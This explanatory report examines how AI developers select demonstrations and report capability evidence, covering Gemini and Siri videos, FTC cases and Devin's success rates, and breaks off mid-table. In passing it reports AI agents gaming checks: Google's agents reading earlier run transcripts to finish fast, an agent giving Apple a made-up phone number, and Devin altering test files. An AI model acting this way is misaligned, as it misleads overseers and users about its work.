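# How AI developers report what their systems can do: selected demonstrations and released operational data

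## Demonstrations, operational data and the effect of selection

AI developers publish several kinds of evidence about what their systems can do. A demonstration is one or a few runs of a system that the developer chose to show an ability. Operational data are records of how a system performed in ordinary use, including its failures. Sample outputs, test scores and summary statistics fall between the two. Customers, investors, researchers and governments use all of this evidence, and usually the developer itself ran the system, kept the records and decided what to release.

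Selection, or cherry-picking, means choosing which results to show after seeing how they turned out. A developer who runs a system ten times and shows only the one run that worked need not say anything false, but the viewer is missing the denominator, the number of attempts. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *The biggest enemy to reliable evidence from Data Science*, writes a rate as n/N, where n is the number of cases of interest and N is the number of all cases, and observes that cherry-picking almost always alters N.

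The problem grows with the length of the task. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can run for days. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten long trials of agents. In one, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having agents write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run). At that price nobody repeats a trial hundreds of times, so many published results rest on a single run.

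### Kinds of evidence, from the least complete to the most

| Evidence | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | What the finished output looks like | Cuts, speed, human help, number of attempts |
| Single unedited run | The steps on screen and the time they took | Earlier failed runs and off-camera preparation |
| Set of chosen successes | The quality and variety of the outputs shown | The share of all outputs that were as good |
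| Benchmark score | The success rate on a fixed set of tasks, if outsiders can rerun it | How many versions the developer tried, and how well the tasks match real work |
| Aggregate statistics | Whether the figures agree with each other and how they change | The records underneath, and which cases the developer counted |
| Full run logs | Each recorded action, error and correction | Whether the developer held back other runs |

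The number of clips generated for Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas advertisement is public, although viewers could not have worked it out from the edited film. According to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad* (2025), five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 generated clips in 30 days, and the team then adjusted colours and cleaned up the pictures.

An unedited run shows viewers much more than selected clips do. In February 2025, Anthropic began a live stream of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game Pokémon Red. Kapoor and colleagues report that the model stayed stuck in one level for nearly 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25. A highlights reel could have left out those hours without altering the remaining footage. Still, a developer decides when a live stream starts and can rehearse in private first.

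Selected successes are more informative when the developer explains how it chose them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, an early language model, with several impressive passages of text. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that staff had chosen them by hand. It also reported that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical subjects. Three months later, the company released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and settings so that outsiders could look at unselected samples.

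A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. The total number of tasks is known, but researchers can still choose which results to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a public collection of data sets for testing classification methods, and quotes papers that reported results on only some of them, in one case 48 of 85, without explaining the choice. To show the danger, the archive's maintainers took a worthless method of their own and picked twenty data sets that made it look good. A developer can similarly test many private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publish only the best score.

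Aggregate statistics are totals, averages and shares that a developer computes from records it does not publish. The method of averaging can change the result. For example, a researcher comparing recommender systems can average accuracy over all ratings, over users or over items, and may reach opposite conclusions about which system is better (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025, *Rigor in AI*).

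A very large number of records does not make up for selection either. In an example from Meng, New York State tests 10,000 of its 19.4 million people for COVID. If the correlation between being infected and getting tested is only 0.005, the results are about as accurate as those from 20 people chosen at random. Meng approximates the effective sample size as f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², where f is the share of the population in the sample (here about 1/2000) and ρ is the correlation. An average over millions of AI sessions has the same weakness if the sessions a company counts differ systematically from the ones it leaves out.

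A run log, the step-by-step record of one agent run, allows the closest inspection. But the logs of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and no person reads them all. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and submit it to Apple's App Store. Only a later round of review revealed that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number. They published the logs partly so that others could find what they had missed.

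### Existence claims and reliability claims

People use demonstrations to support two kinds of claims. An existence claim is that a system can do something at all. A reliability claim is that it does so at some rate, or at least usually.

One real success is enough to show that a system can do a task, even if ninety-nine earlier failures may have made that success expensive. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives a parallel from criminal investigation in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025). Police can legitimately search a whole DNA database for one match because a crime did take place and the matching procedure is reliable, so the many people who did not match cast no doubt on the one who did.

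That reasoning depends on the quality of the check. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad outputs, at least one of ten bad outputs will pass about 40% of the time. *Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, 2026) describes a different kind of false success. Google had a team of agents build an operating system, and the first complete build came suspiciously fast. The agents had been reading conversations from past runs, which staff had forgotten to clear. Google added safeguards against cheating and ran the task again.

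Selecting the best results is also legitimate when the ability is dangerous. In the App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know the best an agent could do with enough money and some help, because an ability that appears today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread. The agent got its app approved, and the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing. A spammer does not need every submission to succeed. Similarly, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and anyone producing fake news with it could throw away the bad half of its output. A warning based on the best result describes the threat fairly when failed attempts take little money or effort and go unnoticed, but if a failure would expose the attacker, the success rate matters too.

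Ordinary customers, by contrast, have to deal with the failures. How much this matters depends on how easily they can recognise a failure. A programmer whose tests catch every error can run an agent ten times and keep the version that passes, and so can actually get best-of-n performance, meaning the best result out of n attempts. A lawyer who has to read ten draft contracts to find the sound one has already done much of the work. That lawyer needs to know the success rate on a single try, which can't be worked out from selected successes, however many there are. The mathematician Terence Tao has raised the related problem of unreported failures in AI work on open problems.

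### What selection does to the numbers

Suppose that a system succeeds at a task 20% of the time and that each try is independent of the others. One try fails with probability 0.8, and ten in a row fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, which is about 0.107. The probability of at least one success in ten tries is therefore

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893, or about 89%.

A developer with a poor system will probably get a good video after an afternoon of attempts. A system that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 92% chance in fifty.

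A viewer who sees a success may wonder whether the system works 20% of the time or 80% of the time. The standard way to weigh such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each possibility. If the developer tried once and would have shown the result whatever happened, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1 in favour of the better system. A viewer who started at even odds should now think there is an 80% chance that the system is the better one.

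If the developer made ten tries and showed a success from among them, the same footage only slightly favours the 80% system. That system produces at least one success with probability 0.9999999 (1 − 0.2¹⁰), and the 20% system does so with probability 0.893. The ratio is about 1.12 to 1, which moves a viewer from even odds to only 53%. If the developer adds that the other nine tries failed, the evidence favours the 20% system by 65,536 to 1, although the footage has not changed.

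A single success is weak evidence of reliability even without selection. A system with a true success rate below 5% would succeed on a single try less than one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence, one unselected success rules out only rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten tries would rule out rates below about 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. If the developer picked the success from ten tries, it rules out only rates below about 0.5%, and if outsiders don't know the number of tries, it sets no useful lower limit.

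Statisticians have long disagreed about researchers who collect data until a result looks significant and then stop, but that dispute does not extend to developers who withhold failures. Mayo holds that stopping this way weakens the evidence, because it makes a false finding easy to get. Followers of the likelihood principle reply that the data are equally strong evidence whatever the stopping plan was. Their argument concerns data reported in full. When a developer withholds the failures, they too have to consider how probable it was that such a video would appear, which gives the ratio of 1.12 to 1.

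The arithmetic assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is often untrue of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of consistency that averages (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. Suppose two agents both score 20% on a benchmark. If one solves each task one time in five, its consistency is 0.36, while if the other always solves the same fifth of the tasks and no others, its consistency is 1. The second agent's developer can make a flawless video in one try by choosing a task the agent always solves, so a useful denominator has to cover tasks as well as tries.

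Reliability is also harder to achieve than a good average success rate. A system that succeeds 80% of the time completes ten tasks in a row only 11% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### What else a demonstration can leave out

Besides the number of attempts, a developer can leave out human help, cost, elapsed time, editing, the presence of earlier solutions in the training data, and the exact version of the system. Google's account of an operating system built by AI agents illustrates most of these gaps, but also includes some good disclosure. The company reported in May 2026 that 93 agents running on its Gemini 3.5 Flash model had built a working system, able to run a version of the game Doom, "from a single prompt". It listed missing features and said that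 the code fell short of what veteran developers write.

Human help can enter before a run as well as during it. Further down, the same post says that the prompting "ended up being many thousands of lines". In a commentary that week, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues asked how many attempts it took to write those lines. They also pointed out that Google claimed the run had no human guidance or corrections but did not define either, leaving it unclear whether, for example, a manual restart would count. Such help can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one trial that Kapoor and colleagues survey, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when left alone, and one succeeded when people guided it.

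Google reported a cost of $916.92 at its public prices, which covers the successful run but not the earlier ones. In the App Store trial, the cost depends heavily on what is counted. The agent spent about $25 on building and submitting the app, but the total came to about $1,000 because it kept checking whether Apple had replied. Setup took another $50 and eight hours of human work. Elapsed time also depends on what is counted, since the agent finished its submission in 45 minutes but Apple's approval took ten days. Google's post gives the number of model calls in its run, 15,314, but not the number of hours.

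Google showed a short video of the agents starting work but did not release the prompt, code or logs. Without the code, outsiders could not test whether the agents had copied an existing operating system. Google itself raised this possibility, noting that simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples. It responded by having the agents reproduce the game-playing program AlphaZero, but other programmers had also publicly reproduced that program long before. The commentary found no comparison of the agents' code with existing code. It still accepted the run as further evidence that agents can work for long periods with little or no human help, which is a claim only about what is possible.

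The version matters because closely related systems can differ sharply. Google says that its Gemini 3.1 Pro model could not do the task. The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, also matters. Google usefully opened the same arrangement of agents to subscribers on its $200-a-month plans, who could try it on their own tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists omitting the model's name and version, the prompts or the settings among failures of disclosure, because nobody can then repeat the study.

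### How medicine keeps its denominators

Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier, and their main remedy was to register trials in advance. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) accepts a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers registered it before the first patient enrolled, according to its *Clinical Trials Registration*. The policy is meant to prevent selective publication and selective reporting, according to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*. The editors do not require anyone to post results, but a registered trial stays on record even if it never leads to a paper.

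Selective publication can hide negative results, as it has with antidepressants. To win approval in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with journal articles. The FDA had files on seven trials of the drug vilazodone. The two published trials were positive, and the five that the company had not published were all negative.

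Reporting has improved since registration began. For antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002, journals accurately reported 4 of the 37 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, or 11%. For those approved between 2008 and 2013, journals accurately reported 7 of 15, or 47%. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but that lawsuits and public attention might have brought much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement of the rules has been weak, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines remains uncollected.

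AI research has no equivalent obligation. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's publication venues do not require researchers to register experiments in advance, and recommends that they start. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. The denominator would then include every variant of prompt and model, as well as repeated runs. Registration suits claims about rates, but makes little sense for exploratory work such as a search for a first success.

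Even there, AI developers would have to decide what counts as an attempt, a question that is settled in a drug trial when the first patient enrols. An agent run costs far less than a trial, and developers start and abandon runs all the time while fixing their software. Kapoor and colleagues made two dry runs before their App Store trial, reported both, and kept them out of Apple's review process. Google could count its cheating run as a failed attempt or as debugging, and the success rate would depend on that choice.

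## Google's Gemini video and the law on staged demonstrations

US advertising law limits how AI developers can stage a demonstration, though they do not have to register their attempts. One widely criticised staged demonstration is "Hands-on with Gemini", a video Google released on 6 December 2023 to introduce its Gemini models. A person draws, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures over a table while talking to the model, and a voice answers almost at once. The video appeared to show a live conversation with a system that could follow speech and video.

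Google made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to a statement to Bloomberg that Android Authority reported. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, had already set out many of the pictures and written prompts on the day of the launch.

The post shows how much help the model received. When Chen gave Gemini a picture of a fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door, and it took two extended fingers for the number two. It named rock, paper, scissors when he put three pictures together and added the hint "it's a game". In the video, a hand makes the gestures one after another and the voice names the game without a hint. For the cup trick, staff wrote out the starting positions and two swaps, with the ball's new position after each, before asking about a third. Chen acknowledged that Gemini would not always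 get this right and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it, but he gave no success rate.

Google spread its disclosures over several places. The video's opening caption called the clips "some of our favorite interactions", so viewers could tell that Google had chosen them. The YouTube description added that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". Viewers had to find the blog post to learn that staff had typed the prompts.

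Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders at Google, defended the video. He wrote that "all prompts and outputs in the video are real" and that Google had made it to "inspire developers", as quoted in HotHardware's *Google Confirms Its Awesome Gemini AI Demo Was Staged And Explains Why*. If the prompts and outputs are real, the video is good evidence that Gemini could give those answers to those written prompts and pictures, but not that it could follow a live conversation.

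The technology soon caught up with the Gemini video. In May 2024 Google introduced Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could see and talk, with a two-part video. Google said it had filmed each part in a single take and in real time. By mid-2025 millions of people were talking to Gemini Live or ChatGPT's voice mode every day, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025).

### Apple's more personal Siri

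Apple got into trouble for showing features that it then could not deliver. In June 2024, Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. The presentation included a version of the voice assistant Siri that could draw on a user's messages and apps. If a user asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking data. In a later advertisement for the iPhone 16, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri to name someone Ramsey had met at a restaurant the month before.

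On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that its personalized Siri features would take "longer than we thought", in a statement printed in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). John Gruber, who writes the blog, soon pointed out that Apple had never demonstrated the features to journalists in person, even with its own staff following a script. He called the 2024 presentation a "concept video".

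Apple's executives denied that the Siri features were vaporware. Craig Federighi, the head of software, said that Apple had filmed "real working software", and Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, said that it worked as shown but made too many errors. 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation* reported both remarks and asked how many takes the videos had needed, which only Apple knows. Federighi told Tom's Guide that Apple had built the demonstrations on a first version of the system, which it had expected to release by December 2024, or by spring at the latest. After months of further work, that version still wasn't good enough, and Apple moved to a second one.

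A figure leaked from an internal meeting fits that explanation. Willison (2025) quotes the journalist Mark Gurman's report that the features worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time. At those rates, a film crew needs fewer than two takes on average to get a success, but a customer who asks five unrelated questions has a 67% to 87% chance of at least one wrong or failed answer. The figure dates from March 2025, so it doesn't show how well the software worked when Apple first showed it nine months earlier.

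The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own watchdog, had meanwhile opened an inquiry as part of its routine monitoring. Its findings appear in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025). Apple's web page had listed features under the words "Available Now", but Apple released several of them months after the iPhone 16 went on sale. NAD found that the footnotes and small print were not clear enough or close enough to the claims. Apple permanently withdrew its "More Personal Siri" video during the inquiry, so NAD did not rule on it. Apple disagreed with the findings on features it had since released, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

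Customers began suing Apple on 19 March 2025, according to the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), and others followed, claiming that they had overpaid for their phones. Apple asked the court to dismiss the combined case, arguing that a delay to two features out of many could not support such "sweeping claims", according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025). Apple later agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing.

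The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) makes no finding on whether Apple misled anyone. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, and the final hearing is due on 24 February 2027, according to Lake's *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (2026). The standard payment is $25 a phone and can rise to $95 if few people claim. The customers' experts estimated that buyers overpaid by about $61 a phone. Over some 37 million phones that is about $2.26 billion, so the settlement is worth roughly 11% of the alleged loss, by the calculation in Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026).

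Shareholders have brought a separate suit. Apple moved to dismiss it in February 2026, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm on the shareholders' side. Apple began releasing its new assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026 (Apple, 2026), 27 months after the original presentation.

### The sandpaper test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal rule on such advertising, bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Consumers cannot sue under the act, so Apple's customers relied on state law.

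The Supreme Court applied section 5 to a staged test in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (Warren, 1965). Television commercials for the shaving cream Rapid Shave showed someone spreading it on what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaving the surface clean. The surface was plexiglass with sand stuck to it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after a soak of about 80 minutes. Colgate had a practical reason for the substitution, since real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on the televisions of the time.

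By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer disputed that the commercials misrepresented how quickly the cream worked. The Court had to decide whether the hidden plexiglass would have been deceptive even if the cream had worked as shown. Colgate and its advertising agency argued that buyers care whether a product performs as promised, not how an advertiser films it.

The Court disagreed and accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that a test had confirmed this, and that viewers were seeing the test themselves. The third claim was false. The Court compared this deception to inventing a testimonial from a respected source, since both make people believe they have proof beyond the seller's word. Such a falsehood is material even if the product is good, because it can persuade someone to buy.

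The ruling allows props as long as they are not offered as proof of a product's qualities. An advertiser can film actors happily eating mashed potato that looks like ice cream, but the same potato becomes deceptive if the commercial invites viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture for themselves. Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, dissented on this part of the case. He thought the legal test should be whether the picture on the screen gave a true impression of the product, regardless of what happened in the studio.

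### What the ruling would cover in an AI video

The ruling fits AI demonstrations that hide a substitution. For example, a developer might show an assistant apparently responding to live speech while staff type the prompts, or have a person secretly write the answers. Viewers would think they had watched a test that never took place, and it would be no defence that the system could have passed it.

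Google's video comes close to this. Vinyals's argument that the outputs were real resembles the one Colgate lost. The delays Google cut are also similar to the 80-minute soak, because people choosing a voice assistant care how long it takes to reply. Google disclosed that it had cut the delays, but not how long they had been.

Still, the FTC might not have won. It would have had to show that reasonable viewers thought the conversation was live and that this mattered to their decisions. Google could have answered that the video was for developers, who could read how it was made in a blog post the same day. The strength of that defense depends on whether a blog post can correct an impression left by a video. NAD's criticism of Apple's footnotes suggests that it can't always do so, but NAD's decisions do not bind a court.

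The Apple case fits the ruling less well. If Federighi's account is right, Apple filmed a real system rather than a mock-up. Its customers complained that they could not get what they had seen.

The ruling mostly doesn't cover selection either. A developer who films fifty genuine runs and shows only the one that succeeded has not used a prop, and viewers are watching a real test. The FTC could still object if the advertisement implied that such results were typical. Its endorsement guidelines already generally require an advertiser who features a customer with unusually good results to state what other buyers can expect. A comparable rule for AI demonstrations would require developers to disclose how often the system succeeds.

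Developers have a reasonable case for making these films. Launch videos are familiar, and few viewers expect an unedited record. Tesla used one in 2016 to promote self-driving. Developers commonly cut out a slow model's pauses, which does little harm if they say so clearly. Google also published enough of its prompts for outsiders to spot how they differed from the video by the next day, and many developers disclose less. But customers are partly paying for an assistant's speed and its ability to manage without hints, so an edit that would be harmless in a film about ice cream can change how good the product looks.

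### Recent cases on false AI claims

Most of the recent enforcement concerns statements about performance, not staged videos. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as part of Operation AI Comply. Three were lawsuits against sellers of online business schemes who had promised that AI would help customers earn large incomes, and courts temporarily halted the schemes. The FTC settled a fourth case with DoNotPay, a legal service, and brought more cases in the following months.

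| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the output matched a human lawyer's work | $193,000 payment and notices to past subscribers |
| Evolv | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects | The scanners missed weapons in schools, including a knife later used in a stabbing | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
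| IntelliVision | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias and had learned from millions of faces | It lacked evidence on bias and had trained on images of about 100,000 people | Ban on unsupported claims |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | The tool did not do so | $1 million payment |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53% | Ban on unsupported accuracy claims and notices to customers |

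All five companies in the table settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The cases rest largely on the rule that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This rule is separate from newer state laws on AI safety reporting and does not require companies to publish their evidence. Workado's case is the closest to the problem of selected results. According to the FTC, the company had built its detector to classify academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text.

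The Trump administration has continued enforcement but narrowed its scope. It brought the Workado case in April 2025, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, the fifth company in Operation AI Comply. The Rytr case concerned a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, not a false claim about what the tool could do.

Investors can also be victims. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million on the claim that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero, that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand, and that Saniger hid this from investors and most of the staff. The Securities and Exchange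 Commission, the US markets regulator, filed a parallel civil suit. The news site The Information had reported in 2022 that people were handling at least 60% of Nate's transactions. The company ran out of money in January 2023, more than two years before the charges.

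## Devin: one coding agent measured four ways

Devin, a coding agent from the San Francisco company Cognition, has a longer public record than most AI products. Since 2024, Cognition has released demonstration videos, a benchmark score and figures on how much of Devin's work people accept, and outsiders have published their own trials. The reported success rates range from 10% to about 70%.

### The Upwork video

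Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), a post by the company's chief executive, presented short videos in which Devin builds a website, fixes a bug in an algebra program and sets up the training of a language model. Wu did not say how many attempts it took to produce them. Few outsiders could try Devin, because Cognition had put new customers on a waiting list.

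One video was about Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Wu wrote that Cognition had given Devin real Upwork jobs "and it could do those too!" The same day, Cognition (2024) announced on X that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork".

A month later the software engineer Carl Brown went through the video in detail on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the job posting. The client wanted to run some existing computer-vision models and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the posting's opening sentence, which did not mention instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin got a model running and wrote a report on the output instead of the instructions the client had asked for.

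In a later newsletter, *Updates: Devin Disappointment, DeepSeek Detail & Defensive Duplication*, Brown (2025) recalled also noticing that Devin was "debugging" code it had written itself. Brown took about 30 minutes to do the job the client had described, while Devin's work took many hours. The client then posted a video of his own about what Devin had got wrong. 80 Level reported no reply from Cognition, and the company's long review of Devin in November 2025 does not mention the episode.

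Brown could check all this because the posting and Devin's files were visible on screen. The video is still fair evidence that Devin could get unfamiliar software working in early 2024, but it does not support the claim that Devin had completed the job.

### The SWE-bench score

Cognition also announced a SWE-bench result at the launch. The benchmark contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that resolved it. An agent receives the report or request and the code as it stood at the time, and passes if the project's tests succeed after its edits. Devin passed 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%. The best earlier model had scored 1.96%, or 4.80% when testers told it which files to edit.

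Three days later, Cognition explained the choice of 570 tasks in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). It had drawn a random quarter of the benchmark's tasks to save time, as the benchmark's creators had done before. A random draw stops a developer from choosing tasks its agent handles well, provided it draws only once. With 570 tasks, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Devin had up to 45 minutes for each task and no human help. It could also run the code and try again after an error, which the earlier models could not. Cognition acknowledged that neither of the earlier models' scores was strictly comparable with Devin's.

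Cognition published Devin's code edits from both failed and successful runs, along with the software it used to grade them. The report doesn't mention releasing run logs. Staff said they inspected the successful runs by hand to make sure Devin had not found the answers online, but outsiders can't repeat that check from the code edits alone.

The released edits let outsiders regrade Devin. OpenDevin, an open-source project, ran them through its own version of the tests and confirmed 76 of the 79 passes. In the other three, which included the leading example of a success in Cognition's report, Devin had changed the test files in ways that conflicted with the official tests. Cognition's procedure, which the report describes, restored those files before grading.

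OpenDevin also found seven passes among the 491 tasks that Cognition had counted as failures, and 120 tasks on which even the original human fix failed. Without those 120, Devin's score becomes 83 of 450, or 18%. Cognition also gave Devin the tests in advance on a sample of 100 tasks, which raised its success rate to 23%. The company warned against comparing that figure with other SWE-bench results. The experiment also revealed a fault in the benchmark, since one task required an error message whose exact wording appeared only in the tests.

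### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024 for $500 a month, so customers could now choose the tasks. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave it 20 tasks at Answer.AI, a research lab, and reported 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin moved data from a note-taking service into a spreadsheet, built a tracker for the positions of planets and produced useful research for a chat bot. In one failure, a team member spent several hours on Devin's attempt at a new feature, then gave up and wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes.

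Three successes in 20 is 15%, but so small a sample fits a wide range of true rates. A common way to find the range, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate p for which the observed 15% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The benchmark score of 13.86% falls within that range, so the trial neither confirmed nor contradicted it.

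Husain and colleagues described every task in an appendix, which lets readers question the grades. They counted the chat-bot research as a success although its code was not fully correct. One inconclusive task was impossible. They had asked Devin to put several applications on a single deployment at Railway, which the hosting service does not allow, and Devin spent more than a day trying. If all three inconclusive results were counted as successes, the success rate would be 30%, with a range of 15% to 52%. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* counted them as failures.

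The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and they were not. Three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that the team relies on and that Devin could not work out. A company that did not use nbdev would have avoided all three, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

Another trial from the same period went no better. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI reported one full and one partial success in ten tasks, for $212 of credits. The engineer was still paying for Devin four months later. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares Devin to having three to five interns for each engineer and calls $500 a month a good investment, even though a human still had to finish the work and Devin still failed at some routine tasks. Getting these results depends on knowing which tasks to give Devin, and the Answer.AI team could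 find no pattern in which tasks would succeed.

### What the merge rate measures

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which the code's owners can review, amend, reject or merge into the main version. According to Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (November 2025), the share of Devin's pull requests that were merged rose from 34% to 67% in a year. Cognition did not say how many pull requests were behind either percentage, how it counted them or whether its own staff's work was included.

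A merge shows that someone with authority over the code accepted the change. It still counts if that person heavily corrected the change first or removes it a month later. The merge rate excludes tasks that never reach a pull request. If customers give Devin 100 tasks, it opens pull requests for 60, and customers merge 40, the merge rate is 67%, but only 40% of the tasks led to accepted code.

Customers' choice of tasks affects the merge rate just as much. Cognition advises them to give Devin tasks that have clear requirements and a checkable result and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, such as fixing known security flaws or moving code to a newer language. It says Devin does worse when projects are ambiguous or people change the requirements midway. The merge rate will rise if customers follow this advice, and also if dissatisfied customers leave.

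Customers' choice of tasks can have a large effect on the merge rate. For example, a hypothetical agent that never improves might have 80% of its easy changes merged and 20% of its hard ones. If 23% of its pull requests are easy, its merge rate is 34%. If customers learn to send it easier work and that share rises to 78%, the rate is 67%. Cognition attributes part of Devin's actual rise to a better understanding of large codebases, which is plausible, but we can't tell from two percentages how much of the rise came from improvements in the agent and how much from the choice of tasks.

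Newer figures come from outside the company and cover only public code. *Devin*, a page by Amplifying that tracks the agent on the code-hosting site GitHub, reports that developers merged 58,822 of Devin's 83,590 pull requests (70.4%) between 24 August and 18 October 2026. Amplifying had reported 60.3% for the eight weeks from 22 June. Devin may have improved between the two periods, but its users also changed. The number of people behind a sample of about 12,600 recent pull requests fell from 1,756 to 1,220.

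Only 13.1% of the merged pull requests had a review recorded on GitHub, and in a sample of 120 the median time to merge was 23 minutes. People reviewed about half of the merged changes in more established projects, defined as those that belong to companies or have at least ten stars from other users. Amplifying warns that a merge does not show that code is correct. Its count also leaves out companies' private code, where much of Devin's paid work takes place, so it cannot confirm Cognition's 67%.

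Passing a benchmark's tests does not guarantee a merge either. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had project maintainers review AI-written changes that had already passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Cognition has since built a benchmark around maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who also defined what they would accept, including style, good tests and no unnecessary changes. Because the tasks are fixed, customers' choices cannot raise the score.

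### Devin in late 2026

The 2024 results are now out of date. In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which divide a software project among several Devin agents and manage it for days or weeks. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, reports that 14,000 engineers at Citigroup use the existing product and that Cognition's annualized revenue, which includes its Windsurf coding product, passed $1 billion in September. Revenue on this scale is good evidence that customers find the products useful, but it cannot be converted into a success rate.

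The company's recent announcements mostly concern volume. In May 2026 Cognition (2026) said that Devin wrote 89% of the company's pull requests. That share doesn't measure how much of the work was accepted, since it would be the same if staff rejected half of everyone's pull requests. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* reported the figure as 89% of the company's code, which is a different quantity because a pull request can contain one line or thousands. In September, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) announced new funding and included a chart of steeply rising monthly usage, measured in units of computing.

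The merge rate's denominator is also changing. Cognition reported in 2026 that schedules, automatic triggers and other Devins started more runs than people did. A merge rate for 2026 would therefore include many tasks that nobody chose individually, and would not be directly comparable with the 67%.

### Why the figures differ

| Evidence | Result | Who chose the tasks | What counted as success |
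|---|---|---|---|
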